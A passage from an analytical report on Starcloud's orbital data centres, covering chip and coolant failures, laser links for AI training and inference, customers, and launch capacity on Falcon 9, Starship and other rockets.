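- 1 − 0.91⁵ = 0.38, so 38% of the chips would be dead after five years

On the ground, a technician replaces a dead chip, so its power and cooling equipment stays in use, but in orbit that equipment would sit idle. Forethought therefore adds 38% to the estimated cost of launch and of everything on the satellite except the chips.

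This is too high if the aim is to deliver a given amount of computing over five years, because most of the chips that die will have worked for some time first. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, gives a formula that accounts for this. Without its term for ageing technology, the amount of hardware an operator must buy, compared with a fleet that never fails, is:

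**λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))**

λ is the failure rate per year and T is the satellite's life in years. A loss of 9% a year means λ is 0.094, so over five years the formula gives 1.25, or 25% extra.

| Chips lost per year | Dead after five years | Extra hardware for the same total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 8% |
| 9% | 38% | 25% |
| 15% | 56% | 46% |

An operator that has promised constant capacity would have to launch more than this, but the later satellites would still have years of life left at the end.

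Forethought's method also counts the cost of some of the solar panels twice. It enlarges the array to make up for ageing cells, then adds 38% for dead chips, although the cells would weaken at almost the same rate as the chips die.

### Whether failure rates on the ground carry over

Meta counted interruptions to a training run, and many of the chips involved may have recovered. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of GPU errors on the Delta supercomputer, cites staff as saying that long-lasting errors usually required a manual reset. A satellite operator can send a reset command by radio.

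Meta's newer figures are also lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions and faulty GPU computing 7.4%. With eight GPUs per server, these two causes amount to faults in about 3% of chips a year, a third of the earlier rate. The team credits fixes for specific faults and aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Isolation helps less in orbit, where nobody can replace the isolated chips.

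Failures in parts that several chips share could increase the losses. Another 18% of the interruptions came from devices on the PCIe connections, which link a server's processor to its GPUs and drives. If each of these faults had permanently disabled a server with eight GPUs, Meta would have lost 15% of its chips a year. The real loss would be much smaller, since some of the faults came from a firmware bug that an update could fix. But if a satellite relies on one pump or power converter for all its chips, a single fault could disable them all.

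Failure rates also tend to be highest when hardware is new and when it wears out, so 54 days of data from one cluster are a poor guide to failures over five years. Starcloud can screen out weak chips by running them under heavy load before launch. But Turyshev warns that vibration during launch can cause hidden damage that appears only once the satellite starts operating. One of Starcloud-1's other GPUs, an A6000, failed during launch.

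Forethought's 9% is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 3% to 15%. Turyshev assumes 12% a year for replaceable 5-kilowatt computing units, and presents that as a planning figure that flight data may change.

### Debris and coolant leaks

Forethought considers debris a modest threat to individual satellites because SpaceX has had no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink operation. That record is reassuring for satellites in general, but Starlink satellites are not known to have large radiators full of pumped coolant. A small hole disables only a few cells in a solar panel but can drain an entire coolant loop.

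Turyshev calculates that a 25 kg computing unit drawing 5 kilowatts would then warm by about 0.4 °C a second and use up a 25 °C safety margin in about a minute. The satellite would have to cut the power automatically to keep the chips from overheating.

Turyshev allows for one radiator failure or puncture per megawatt every ten years. For a 200-kilowatt satellite, that is a 2% chance a year, or about 10% over five years. With a single coolant loop, any leak would end the satellite's computing. Dividing the radiator into sections that valves can isolate would limit the loss to one section, but Starcloud-3 has little room for the extra weight.

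### Old chips on a working satellite

Even a satellite with no failures becomes outdated as chips improve. Forethought expects new chips to do five to ten times as much computing per watt every few years. If efficiency improves fivefold in five years, a Starcloud-3 near the end of its life would need 200 kilowatts for work that new chips could do with 40.

An operator on the ground can install new chips and keep the building, power supply and cooling, whose cost Forethought spreads over 20 years. A satellite's panels and radiators usually burn up with its chips. This disadvantage is limited because operators on the ground also keep expensive chips for several years. But they can choose when to replace them, and they have most reason to do it early when power is scarce, which is also what makes orbit attractive.

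### Spares, short lives and robots

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare capacity the simplest answer to failed chips. Turyshev gives the example of a cluster that loses a tenth of its capacity once every five years. If each replacement takes 180 days to arrive from Earth, the cluster loses about 1% of its computing over the five years. If a spare satellite already in orbit is ready within a day, the loss falls to less than 0.01%. Spares protect customers from interruptions, but the operator still pays for the broken hardware.

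Starcloud's main answer is to replace whole satellites about every five years. Turyshev warns that this can be wasteful, because replacing five-tonne, 100-kilowatt satellites every four years would mean launching 12.5 tonnes a year per megawatt, ten times as much as replacing only their computing units. But Starcloud-3 is supposed to be much lighter, at 15 kg per kilowatt. With a five-year life, replacing everything would take only 3 tonnes a year per megawatt, compared with 5.3 to 9 tonnes of spares and supplies for Turyshev's own robot-maintained cluster. Throwing satellites away is therefore sensible if Starcloud meets its weight target, but the advantage largely disappears if the satellites weigh twice as much.

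Robotic repair would also need a different satellite design. Turyshev allows 3 to 7.5 kg per kilowatt for robots, tools and replaceable parts, which would add 600 to 1,500 kg to a three-tonne Starcloud-3. Each megawatt would need about 400 operations and 560 to 700 hours of robot work a year, mostly to replace ageing equipment on schedule. All 88,000 satellites would need the equivalent of 1,100 to 1,400 robots working around the clock, not counting travel time between satellites.

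## Data links and the work that suits orbit

Starcloud-3 would send and receive data through two laser terminals, each carrying up to 25 gigabits a second. That is ample for answering questions from people on the ground, but far too slow for training a large model across many satellites.

### Why training needs fast links and inference does not

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on different parts of the training data at the same time. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and calculates slightly different corrections to its parameters, called gradients. The groups have to average their gradients before the next step, or their copies would drift apart. This requires exchanging at least one number for every parameter at every step.

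For a model with a trillion parameters, one pass of 16-bit gradients over a single 25-gigabit link would take almost 11 minutes:

- 1 trillion numbers × 16 bits = 16 trillion bits
- 16 trillion bits ÷ 25 billion bits a second = 640 seconds

These transfers would take two years in a run of 100,000 steps, even if each step needed only one pass. On the ground, the connections between Google's TPUs carry hundreds of gigabits a second per chip, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Van Berkel cites a model from the Belgian research institute imec in which communication still takes 20% to 50% of the time needed to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

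Inference is much easier because the parameters are already in the satellite's memory. A trillion 16-bit parameters take up two terabytes, and the 72-GPU racks of 2024 have more than 13. Only the question and the answer have to cross the link, and one turn of a conversation is a few kilobytes (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, *AstraLLM*, 2026).

Gaalema and colleagues estimate an energy use of 0.21 joules per token for a satellite with a 45 °C radiator. At that rate, a Starcloud-3 with about 180 kilowatts for computing could generate roughly 850,000 tokens a second. At four bytes of text per token, that is 27 megabits a second, about a thousandth of what one terminal can carry. All 88,000 satellites together would produce 2.4 terabits of text a second, which fewer than 100 terminals could carry. Images and video need more capacity, but one terminal could carry 5,000 video streams of 5 megabits a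 second.

### The Starlink terminal order

On 26 May 2026 Starcloud announced a contract with SpaceX for more than 50 Starlink Mini Lasers, enough for two on each of more than 25 satellites. The terminals reach 25 gigabits a second at up to 4,000 km, and faster speeds over shorter distances. Starcloud expected to have the first in orbit within a year, on Starcloud-2. Johnston said most of the order was for Starcloud-3, according to SpaceNews' *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*. The companies did not disclose the price.

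The terminals connect to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which relay data to one another by laser and then to the ground. A Starcloud satellite can therefore stay in contact for most of its orbit without waiting to fly over a ground station, and the company does not have to build its own ground network. Starlink also supplies precise position data, which helps satellites avoid collisions.

Johnston acknowledged that 25 gigabits a second is modest by ground standards, but told SpaceNews that it gives a 200-kilowatt satellite more external connectivity per watt than the average data centre has. That is 125 gigabits a second per megawatt. He may be right, but training depends on the links inside a data centre, which his comparison leaves out. He also leaves them out when he says in the press release that the lasers turn "individual satellites into a functioning distributed data center". That fairly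 describes many satellites answering separate requests, but not a group of satellites training one model.

The order also makes Starcloud more dependent on SpaceX, which would carry its data as well as launch its satellites. Starcloud could move to another relay network, such as Kepler's, but would probably have to change the hardware. The order is small compared with the 176,000 terminals that 88,000 satellites would need.

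### One gigawatt on the ground and in orbit

In July 2026 van Berkel, an engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground with a constellation of 8,000 satellites. He assumed that a 100-kilowatt satellite does as much computing as a 120-kilowatt rack, so the main difference between the two is the network.

He measured each network by its bisection bandwidth, the data it can carry per second between its two halves. The racks on the ground use a Clos network, in which layers of switches provide many parallel routes between any two racks. The satellites fly a few hundred metres apart and form either a flat grid, where each one has laser links to four neighbours, or a cube, where each has six. The last satellite in every row also links back to the first.

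| | Ground | Flat grid | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection bandwidth | ½ × N × W × B | 2 × N^(1/2) × B | 2 × N^(2/3) × B |
| Speed of one link (B) | 100 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| Result for N = 8,000 | 28,800 TB/s | 2.25 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| Delay across the network | 4 μs | 1,800 μs | 600 μs |

N is the number of racks or satellites, and W is the number of links from each rack, which van Berkel sets at 72. The ½ reflects a ground network with half the capacity needed for every rack to send at full speed. The 2 appears because rows that loop back on themselves have to be cut in two places to separate the halves. Van Berkel omits the 2 from his running text but includes it in his results. For the cube, N^(2/3) is 400, so the bandwidth is 2 × 400 × 12.5 gigabytes a second, or 10 terabytes a second. The ground network has 2,880 times as much.

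To turn bandwidth into training speed, van Berkel considers a model with a trillion parameters that learns from about a million tokens per step. Training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and he assumes that 12 bytes per parameter have to cross between the halves of the network at each step. The chips therefore do 500,000 operations for each byte that crosses:

**6 × 1,000,000 ÷ 12 = 500,000**

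At 10 terabytes a second, the cube could support 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The ground data centre would manage about 2 × 10²¹, half its chips' theoretical maximum, with its network running well below its limit. On these figures, training would be 400 times slower in the cube than on the ground, and almost 1,800 times slower in the flat grid. Van Berkel calls his model crude and says only that it roughly indicates training would cost at least 100 times as much.

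He found no such penalty for inference, provided each model fits on one satellite. The limit is then how fast the chips can read their own memory, which is the same in orbit as on the ground. Today he would use a handful of racks to serve a trillion-parameter model to many users, but he expects more efficient chips to let one satellite do the job.

His result for training depends heavily on the batch size, the number of tokens per step. A million is low for a model this large. Meta used up to 16 million for the biggest version of Llama 3. A batch that size would cut the cube's disadvantage from 400 times to 25. However, many leading models now use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so they do less arithmetic per token but still exchange gradients for every parameter. That makes the network a tighter limit again.

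Van Berkel also sees no obvious alternative to averaging the gradients at every step, but researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models on separate groups of chips that exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. Such methods would suit satellites well, although most published experiments have used models far smaller than the leading ones.

Starcloud's satellites would be much worse connected than van Berkel's. He assumed links of 100 gigabits a second, four times the speed of Starcloud's terminals at long range. Each Starcloud-3 would have only two terminals, so the satellites could form a ring but not a grid. Only two links would join the halves of the ring, however many satellites it contained. Their combined capacity would be about 6 gigabytes a second, compared with 1,600 times as much between the halves of the cube.

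### Google's cluster of 81 satellites

Google's solution is to fly the satellites very close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a more distant receiver collects less of its light. Over 5,000 km the beam grows to at least 95 metres in radius, and a 10 cm telescope collects less than two millionths of a watt. The fast transceivers in data centres need hundreds of times as much.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, at an altitude of 650 km, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. At these distances each satellite would receive enough light to use 24 colours of laser at once, each carrying 400 gigabits a second. The total would be 9.6 terabits a second, close to the 10 terabits a second they think training needs. When satellites are less than about 5 km apart, a telescope could also be divided into several smaller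 ones, each with its own beam, which would raise the speed further.

The satellites would need little fuel to stay together. Their orbits would differ slightly but take the same time, so the cluster would change shape twice per orbit and then return to its original arrangement. The Earth's bulge disturbs this pattern, but with a small adjustment to the orbits, a satellite one kilometre from the cluster's centre would need a velocity correction of less than 3 metres per second a year.

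If the 81 satellites formed a nine-by-nine grid, nine links would join its two halves. At 10 terabits a second each, they would carry about 11 terabytes a second, slightly more than in van Berkel's cube of 8,000 satellites. Links that fast would let the cube train models at a quarter of the speed on the ground, even with his small batches. With batches of 16 million tokens, bandwidth would no longer limit training. Van Berkel still thinks the delays across so many satellites would slow training, and an operator would have to keep up to 48,000 laser beams on target. He thinks it is optimistic to expect affordable training of leading models in orbit within ten years.

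That looks reasonable given how little anyone has tested. On a laboratory bench, Google's team has sent data across a short gap at 800 gigabits a second in each direction, a twelfth of the planned speed. The prototype it launched in October flies alone, so it cannot test a formation. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* that the prototype is meant to test how the TPUs withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures.

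Starcloud could not easily copy Google's design with Starcloud-3. To supply 200 kilowatts, a solar array ten metres wide would have to be 50 to 120 metres long, which is about the distance between Google's satellites. A cluster of 81 Starcloud-3s would have less than 15 megawatts for computing, under a twentieth of the 300 megawatts that Johnston gives for the largest data centre on the ground. A single very large satellite would not need laser links. In Gaalema and colleagues' 16-megawatt design, copper connections half a metre long carry 800 gigabits a second between neighbouring panels.

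### When processing in orbit pays

Thummala and Falco (2025), in *When to compute in space*, offer a method for choosing where to process a spacecraft's data: on its own computer, in an orbital data centre, at a ground station or in a data centre on the ground. The method first rules out any place that is too slow, unreliable, inaccurate, expensive or illegal for the job. It then scores the rest on measures such as energy use and the quality of their links, and takes a weighted average. Their criteria favour orbit when:

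- the answer has to arrive sooner than the ground could deliver it
- the link to the ground is slow or often unavailable
- processing shrinks the data a lot, so that there is much less to send down
- the cost is acceptable, and the law and the mission's security rules allow it

Security can rule out using an orbital data centre whatever the score. If the centre cannot manage a mission's encryption keys, for example, some data can never be sent there.

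Thummala and Falco try the method on two invented cases. In one, a spacecraft has to detect a cyberattack within a quarter of a second, which rules out both options on the ground. The orbital data centre scores 0.745 and the spacecraft's own computer 0.742. Before a deduction for missing data, the spacecraft's computer was ahead, 0.806 to 0.801, but the paper lists the same data for both. This is effectively a tie, which suggests that a good computer on board may often be enough.

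In the other case, AI training, a data centre on the ground scores 0.784 and a cluster like Google's scores 0.675, even though Thummala and Falco assume that training costs less in orbit ($10 per unit of work, compared with $12 on the ground). The scores are not evidence about real systems, because the inputs are hypothetical and the weights are a matter of judgement. The criteria are more useful, and applying them leads to quite different conclusions for the three kinds of work Starcloud hopes to do.

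### Analysing satellite images

Satellites capture images in orbit, so only instructions have to be sent up. A satellite monitoring wildfires could send its pictures by laser to a Starcloud satellite, which would run an AI model on them and send down the location of each fire. The pictures might take up 100 gigabytes and the locations a few kilobytes. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI on satellites, describes a general shift from relaying raw data towards processing it on board, as sensors produce more data and users want results in real time.

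Analysing Earth observation data is the most natural work for an orbital data centre, and Starcloud names wildfire detection, weather forecasting and other such analysis as its near-term uses. But the lasers that can send this data to a Starcloud satellite also weaken the case for processing it there, because they can send it just as quickly into the Starlink network and down to a data centre on the ground. At 25 gigabits a second, 100 gigabytes takes 32 seconds to send by either route. Muon Space, which builds satellites for other companies, is fitting the same laser terminals to its Halo design. An Earth observation company with such a link could process its images on the ground, unless the relay were expensive or congested or the result were extremely urgent.

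Starcloud also competes with small chips on the imaging satellites themselves, which can discard cloudy or empty pictures before sending anything. Its best opportunities are therefore jobs that need more computing power than those chips have and are too urgent to send to the ground, or jobs that combine images from several satellites. That could be a good business for dozens of satellites, but it probably wouldn't use gigawatts of computing. The case for processing data in space is stronger further from Earth, for example in lunar orbit, where links are slower and scarcer.

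### Answering users on the ground

A user's question would travel to a Starlink ground station, up to a relay satellite, through several others and then to a compute satellite. The answer would return in the same way. The available routes and their delays keep changing as the satellites move, according to *AsterMind V1* (2026), a framework for simulating such systems.

The delay depends mainly on the user's local time. Users at noon or midnight can be 10,000 km from a dawn-dusk orbit. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) calculates a round trip of about 5 milliseconds for a user directly below the orbit and 80 for one at noon on the equator, not counting queues or detours. Someone chatting with a model wouldn't notice 80 milliseconds, but an AI agent that made 100 calls to tools on the ground, one after another, would spend about eight extra seconds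 waiting.

Satellite motion also complicates long conversations. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each reply, a satellite stores intermediate results in a key-value cache. Lin and colleagues use a median pause of 106 seconds between a user's messages, during which the satellite holding the cache moves about 800 km. The network can route the next message to that satellite, which adds a few milliseconds of delay. Or a nearer satellite can fetch the cache, which is often hundreds of megabytes, or rebuild it from the text.

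In their simulation, when each ground station chose the fastest option for its own user, requests piled up on a few satellites and waited an average of 82 milliseconds for a GPU. Accounting for the delay to later users cut the wait to 3.5 milliseconds. The simulation assumed lasers of 400 gigabits a second between compute satellites, 16 times as fast as Starcloud's. With slower links, Starcloud would have more reason to send the message to the cache instead of moving the cache.

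Links become a serious limit only when several satellites share the work of one model. Data centres often use some machines to process the prompt and others to generate the answer, because the two jobs strain the hardware differently. Troch and colleagues examine putting these machines on separate satellites, which means sending a cache of data from one to the other. For the open model Qwen3-235B, the cache is 3.15 gigabytes for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and 12.6 gigabytes for one of 32,000. Sending it would take one to four seconds at 25 gigabits a second. At 800 gigabits a second, the transfer would account for only 4% to 6% of the user's wait for the first word, even at a distance of 1,000 km.

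Splitting the model's layers between satellites is much harder, because data must go back and forth at every layer for every token. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers. With satellites 100 km apart, the signal's travel time alone would add 63 milliseconds per token and limit each user to about 16 tokens a second, whatever the link's bandwidth. Troch and colleagues conclude that satellites sharing a model this way would have to fly within about a kilometre of each other.

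A Starcloud-3 with a full rack of GPUs could avoid both problems by keeping each model on board, so inference for users on the ground is technically well suited to orbit. But it meets few of Thummala and Falco's conditions, because the data starts and ends on the ground and is small enough to send anywhere. A customer would have no reason to use a satellite unless Starcloud could offer computing more cheaply or sooner than a data centre on the ground.

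### Training large models

Training data could be sent to orbit in hours or days. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, about what Meta used for Llama 3, take up about 60 terabytes, which one terminal could receive in about five and a half hours. A petabyte of video would take less than four days. The finished model, with a trillion 16-bit parameters, could be sent down in 640 seconds, the same time as one pass of gradients. For text, at least, Starcloud would not need the shuttles full of storage drives that its founders proposed in 2024.

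Training a large model across several satellites requires them to exchange data repeatedly, and the Starlink terminals are too slow for this. Starcloud still lists training as a long-term use of the terminals. This is reasonable for jobs that fit on one satellite, such as fine-tuning a model on a customer's data, and Starcloud-1 has already run a very small job of this kind. Training a leading model would require either a formation like Google's, with different satellites and much faster lasers, or a single structure like Starcloud-4.

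### Starcloud's customers and revenue

Starcloud-2 will be the company's first satellite to run commercial cloud computing. Its only named customer is Crusoe, which builds data centres and rents out GPUs on the ground. Starcloud also lists Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Google as partners, but has not said what, if anything, they will pay for. According to The Next Web, the two satellites booked for 2027 will run inference for customers that include unnamed US government agencies.

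Much of the early income will come from hosted payloads, the equipment that other organisations are paying to put on board. Johnston told SpaceNews in March that these payloads "actually cover the whole cost of the development" of Starcloud-2, and cited demand from the Department of Defense and Earth observation companies. Starcloud has not published the contracts or the satellite's cost, so outsiders cannot check this. Johnston's forecast of a profit on the satellite includes the cost of launch, but it is unclear whether "development" does too.

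The claim is plausible, because defence customers often pay well for a place on a satellite. GPU rental alone could hardly cover the cost of Starcloud-2, which has enough power for perhaps ten H100s. At $3 an hour each, ten running continuously would earn about $260,000 a year, while even the much smaller Starcloud-1 cost about $3 million.

Hosted payloads, however, are weak evidence of demand for Starcloud-3. Their owners are paying for a place in orbit with power and a data link, which a data centre on the ground cannot provide. Most buyers of AI computing could get what they need on the ground. Crusoe's purchase is more informative because its own customers can choose between orbit and the ground, but Starcloud has not said how much computing Crusoe will take or at what price.

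## Getting the satellites launched

Starcloud can serve customers from Starcloud-3 only if it finds rockets to launch the satellites. The two Starcloud-2 flights booked for 2027 are a small part of the launch cost. SpaceX advertises rideshare places at $350,000 for the first 50 kg and $7,000 for each further kilogram (Halliwell, 2026, *I booked the first used Falcon 9 booster*). At those prices, a 450 kg satellite costs about $3.15 million to launch, and the pair would use 2.5% of the August round. The launch money is mostly for 2028 and later, when places will be much harder to find. Johnston told TechCrunch that "one of the biggest costs is now on securing your launch capacity", according to The Next Web.

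### The end of Falcon 9

Johnston says Falcon 9 is scheduled to end in 2028, but SpaceX has not formally announced a date. On 22 August 2026, the day after Starcloud announced its round, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would shift production to Starship once the new rocket was "flying reliably several times per week" (Dinner, 2026, *Goodbye, Falcon 9*). Starship is still far from meeting that condition.

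The 2028 date comes from SpaceX's booking policy, which no longer lets customers reserve Falcon 9 flights beyond the end of that year (Dominik, *A New Era for Space Launch?*, 2026). Customers put the cut-off for rideshares at late 2028 or early 2029. In September, executives at a Paris conference said privately that it had become effectively impossible to buy any commercial Falcon 9 flight (Foust, *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9*, 2026). SpaceX's May prospectus says the rocket will remain important for NASA crews and national security payloads, so it will probably keep flying after 2028, but not for companies like Starcloud.

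The executives were exaggerating slightly, because a company with enough money can still get a launch on a Falcon 9, especially if it buys a whole rocket or buys space from a company that has. In August the spacecraft company Portal Space Systems announced that it had bought a whole Falcon 9 for a 2028 mission. It is reselling the spare room, and Kepler has booked places for ten of its relay satellites. *Astranis Plans Dedicated Falcon 9 to Launch 6 MicroGEO Satellites* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the satellite operator Astranis moved six satellites to a Falcon 9 of their own in October.

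Starcloud-3 always needed Starship, so the end of Falcon 9 does not change the main plan. But it removes the fallback of continuing to launch Starcloud-2s until Starship was ready. It will also push other Falcon 9 customers towards Starship, where they will compete with Starcloud for launch slots.

### How a launch reservation works

A satellite company can buy a whole rocket or a place on a shared one. The contract normally sets a launch period of weeks or months, which narrows to a date as the flight approaches. The customer pays a deposit and then instalments before launch, so a company that wants many flights has to commit a lot of money years before its satellites bring in any revenue.

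If a faulty part delays a satellite booked on a shared flight, the rocket will launch without it. Under SpaceX's rideshare terms, the customer can then put its payment towards another flight for a fee of 5% to 10%, which would be roughly $160,000 to $315,000 for a Starcloud-2. Halliwell, who bought launches for the satellite operator SES and now invests in space companies, points out that the lost time is harder to calculate than the fee. If Starcloud-2 were delayed again, to the end of 2028, there might be no later Falcon 9 flight to move to.

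Halliwell would ask any satellite company which flight it has booked, what it has agreed to pay and what it will do if it loses its place. Starcloud has identified a flight only for 2027, and has not given a price or a backup plan.

### What full reuse means

Starship has two stages. The Super Heavy booster lifts the rocket off the ground, and the upper stage, called Ship, carries the satellites to orbit. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower, then refuel them and fly them again. With Falcon 9, SpaceX lands and reuses the booster but loses an upper stage on every flight.

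The price depends on reuse because a rocket costs far more to build than to fuel. Ignoring overheads, the cost of a flight is roughly:

**B ÷ n + R**

B is the cost of building the rocket, n is the number of times it flies, and R is the cost of fuel, inspection and repairs for each flight. Suppose, for illustration, that a rocket costs $100 million to build and $5 million per flight to operate. If it flies once, the flight costs $105 million, and if it flies 20 times, each flight costs $10 million. Repairs matter so much because each of the 20 flights would cost $45 million if work on the heat shield and engines raised the operating cost to $40 million.

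Satellite companies hope Starship will cut their launch costs. K2 Space, in which Halliwell's firm has invested, has a two-tonne satellite that costs about $7.2 million to launch on Falcon 9 and would cost an estimated $600,000 on Starship if the rocket delivers what SpaceX promises. At the same rates, launching a three-tonne Starcloud-3 would cost $10.8 million on Falcon 9 or $900,000 on Starship.

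### What Starship's test flights have shown

Starship made much more progress in the autumn of 2026 than in the months before Starcloud's round. The table covers the four flights of its current, third version.

| Flight | Date | Ship | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | May 2026 | one engine stopped early | turned the wrong way after separation and was lost |
| 13 | July 2026 | restarted an engine in space and splashed down intact | hit the sea hard, with 5 of 13 landing engines firing |
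| 14 | 28 September 2026 | reached orbit for the first time and released 26 Starlink satellites | no catch |
| 15 | 13–14 November 2026 | released 26 more satellites and returned to the tower's arms | diverted to the sea and exploded |

Details of the first two flights come from Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026) and Payload's *Starship sticks the water landing on flight 13*. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) describes the other two.

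In August, Musk postponed the first attempt to catch a Ship by a few months, and SpaceX caught one less than three months later. A Ship that returns to its launch site could in principle fly again within days because it avoids the long journey back from an ocean landing. But *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that SpaceX still has to check the heat shield, engines and other systems. By early December, no Ship had flown twice.

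Boosters have done better, though not recently. SpaceX has caught three and flown two of them again (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*). One of the two kept 24 of its 33 engines for its second flight, in October 2025, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship • Flight 11*. All three were earlier versions, and SpaceX has not yet caught a third-version booster. On Flight 15, the booster aborted its return to the tower after a low-fuel alarm.

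Starship's next flight could come as early as 16 December. SpaceX has already test-fired all six of the Ship's engines on the ground (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). A launch that day would come 33 days after Flight 15, which would be the shortest gap between Starship flights and close to SpaceX's target of one a month.

Starship therefore looks likely to be able to put Starcloud-3s in orbit in late 2028. Cheap launches are less certain, because they depend on flying both stages many times with little repair, which SpaceX has not yet done with either stage.

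Starship's capacity is also unproven. Johnston expects 50 Starcloud-3s to fit on one flight, but the two orbital flights released 26 Starlink satellites each. Published estimates put these at around two tonnes apiece, so each flight probably carried about 50 tonnes, half of what SpaceX says the rocket can lift. SpaceX may have kept the loads light out of caution, since these were test flights.

### How many flights 88,000 satellites need

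At three tonnes each, 88,000 satellites would weigh 264,000 tonnes. Launching them at 100 tonnes per flight would take 2,640 flights, or slightly more because each rocket can carry only whole satellites.

| Assumption | Satellites per flight | Flights for 88,000 | Years at 165 flights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tonnes per flight, Johnston's 50 satellites | 50 | 1,760 | 11 |
| 100 tonnes per flight | 33 | 2,667 | 16 |
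| Room for only 26 satellites | 26 | 3,385 | 21 |
| 70 tonnes per flight | 23 | 3,827 | 23 |
| 100 tonnes per flight, satellites of 6.4 tonnes | 15 | 5,867 | 36 |

The third row shows the effect of volume. Each satellite has to fold up perhaps 1,000 square metres of solar panel and 200 or more of radiator, and if the folded package is too thick, the rocket will be full before it reaches its weight limit. The 70-tonne case is included because a rocket can carry less to a near-polar orbit than to the easiest low orbit, since it gets no help from the Earth's rotation. The last row uses the weight of a 200-kilowatt satellite built from parts closer to existing hardware. A heavier satellite would hurt Starcloud more than any other problem in the table.

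The last column assumes 165 flights a year, the number Falcon 9 made in 2025. Starship flew four times between January and early December 2026. Even if Starship matched Falcon 9's rate and flew only for Starcloud, the satellites would start wearing out before it had launched them all.

Falcon 9 went from 11 flights in 2019 to 165 in 2025, a fifteenfold increase in six years. If Starship flies five times in 2026 and its flight rate then grows at the same pace, it will make about 75 flights in 2032 and, around 2037, reach the 530 a year needed to maintain the full constellation. Its flight rate could grow faster than Falcon 9's, since SpaceX would not have to build a new upper stage for every flight. Musk's target of 10,000 launches a year by 2030 looks wildly optimistic, but Starcloud would need only about 5% of those launches. The full constellation therefore makes sense only if SpaceX gets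 a good part of the way to that target.

A smaller business would need far fewer rockets. Ten flights carrying 33 satellites each would put 66 megawatts in orbit, thousands of times what Starcloud plans to have there in 2027. But the factory's target output of 100 satellites a week would fill three Starships a week, which is almost as many flights a year as Falcon 9 made in 2025.

### Other rockets

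New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket, is the closest substitute for Starship. Blue Origin advertises a capacity of about 45 tonnes to low orbit, enough to carry the weight of 15 Starcloud-3s. But a New Glenn exploded in May 2026, and in July the company still did not know why, according to The Next Web's *Starship came home in one piece*. The rocket was still grounded in mid-September. Google ordered a New Glenn launch for its Suncatcher satellites in November anyway (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*), so at least one well-informed customer expects the rocket to return to service.

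Blue Origin hopes to fly an upgraded version of its rocket more than 100 times a year, but did not say at the Paris conference when it would reach that rate. Blue Origin also has its own plans for orbital data centres, so if Starcloud switched to it from SpaceX, Starcloud would still depend on a competitor.

The other rockets are smaller or further from regular service. Vulcan, built by United Launch Alliance, was also grounded in September. It can lift about 27 tonnes, or nine Starcloud-3s, but each flight discards the whole rocket, so launching a large constellation on it would be expensive. Rocket Lab's Neutron had not reached the launch pad by August and would carry about four Starcloud-3s. Halliwell estimates that Neutron and Relativity Space's Terran R may not fly regularly until 2033 or 2034.

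Other satellite companies are already diversifying their launch options. Planet, which built Google's prototype, has signed for several launches on Nova, a new rocket from Stoke Space, as SatNews reports in *Planet Contracts Stoke Space for Multi-Launch Agreement Across Nova Rocket Fleet* (2026). The radar satellite company ICEYE has agreed to explore flights on Europe's Ariane 6, but has announced no date. Both rockets could be useful for satellites the size of Starcloud-2, but neither could launch thousands of Starcloud-3s.

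Cowboy Space decided that there would not be enough rockets for its data centres and raised $275 million towards building its own. But new rockets are usually late (Rocket Lab originally planned to launch Neutron in 2024), and $275 million is a modest budget for developing both a large rocket and a new kind of satellite. Starcloud was probably right not to build its own rocket, since it already relies on other unproven hardware.

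### SpaceX as supplier and rival

Starcloud relies on SpaceX for launches, laser terminals and data relay, while SpaceX's Starmind satellites would compete with Starcloud's. Even if SpaceX accepted Starcloud's business, it could offer late launch dates, or launch its own satellites at cost while charging Starcloud a price that left it unable to compete.

SpaceX seems likely to sell to Starcloud anyway. It has often launched competitors' satellites on Falcon 9, including internet satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, and in October it launched Google's AI satellite. These launches earn SpaceX money that could otherwise go to Blue Origin. SpaceX would also profit from Starcloud's success through sales of terminals and data relay. American competition law rarely forces a company to deal with a rival, so these commercial incentives protect Starcloud better than the law does. But SpaceX depends on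 government contracts and licences, so it may not want a public fight over access to space.

Those precedents come from Falcon 9, which has capacity to spare. In 2025, 122 of its 165 flights carried Starlink satellites, leaving 43, or about a quarter, for everyone else. If SpaceX flew Starship once a month and divided the flights the same way, outside customers would get about three a year. NASA's Moon programme needs several Starship launches for each landing, so it could use all three. For a one-quarter share to give Starcloud 530 flights a year, SpaceX would have to fly Starship about 2,000 times a year.

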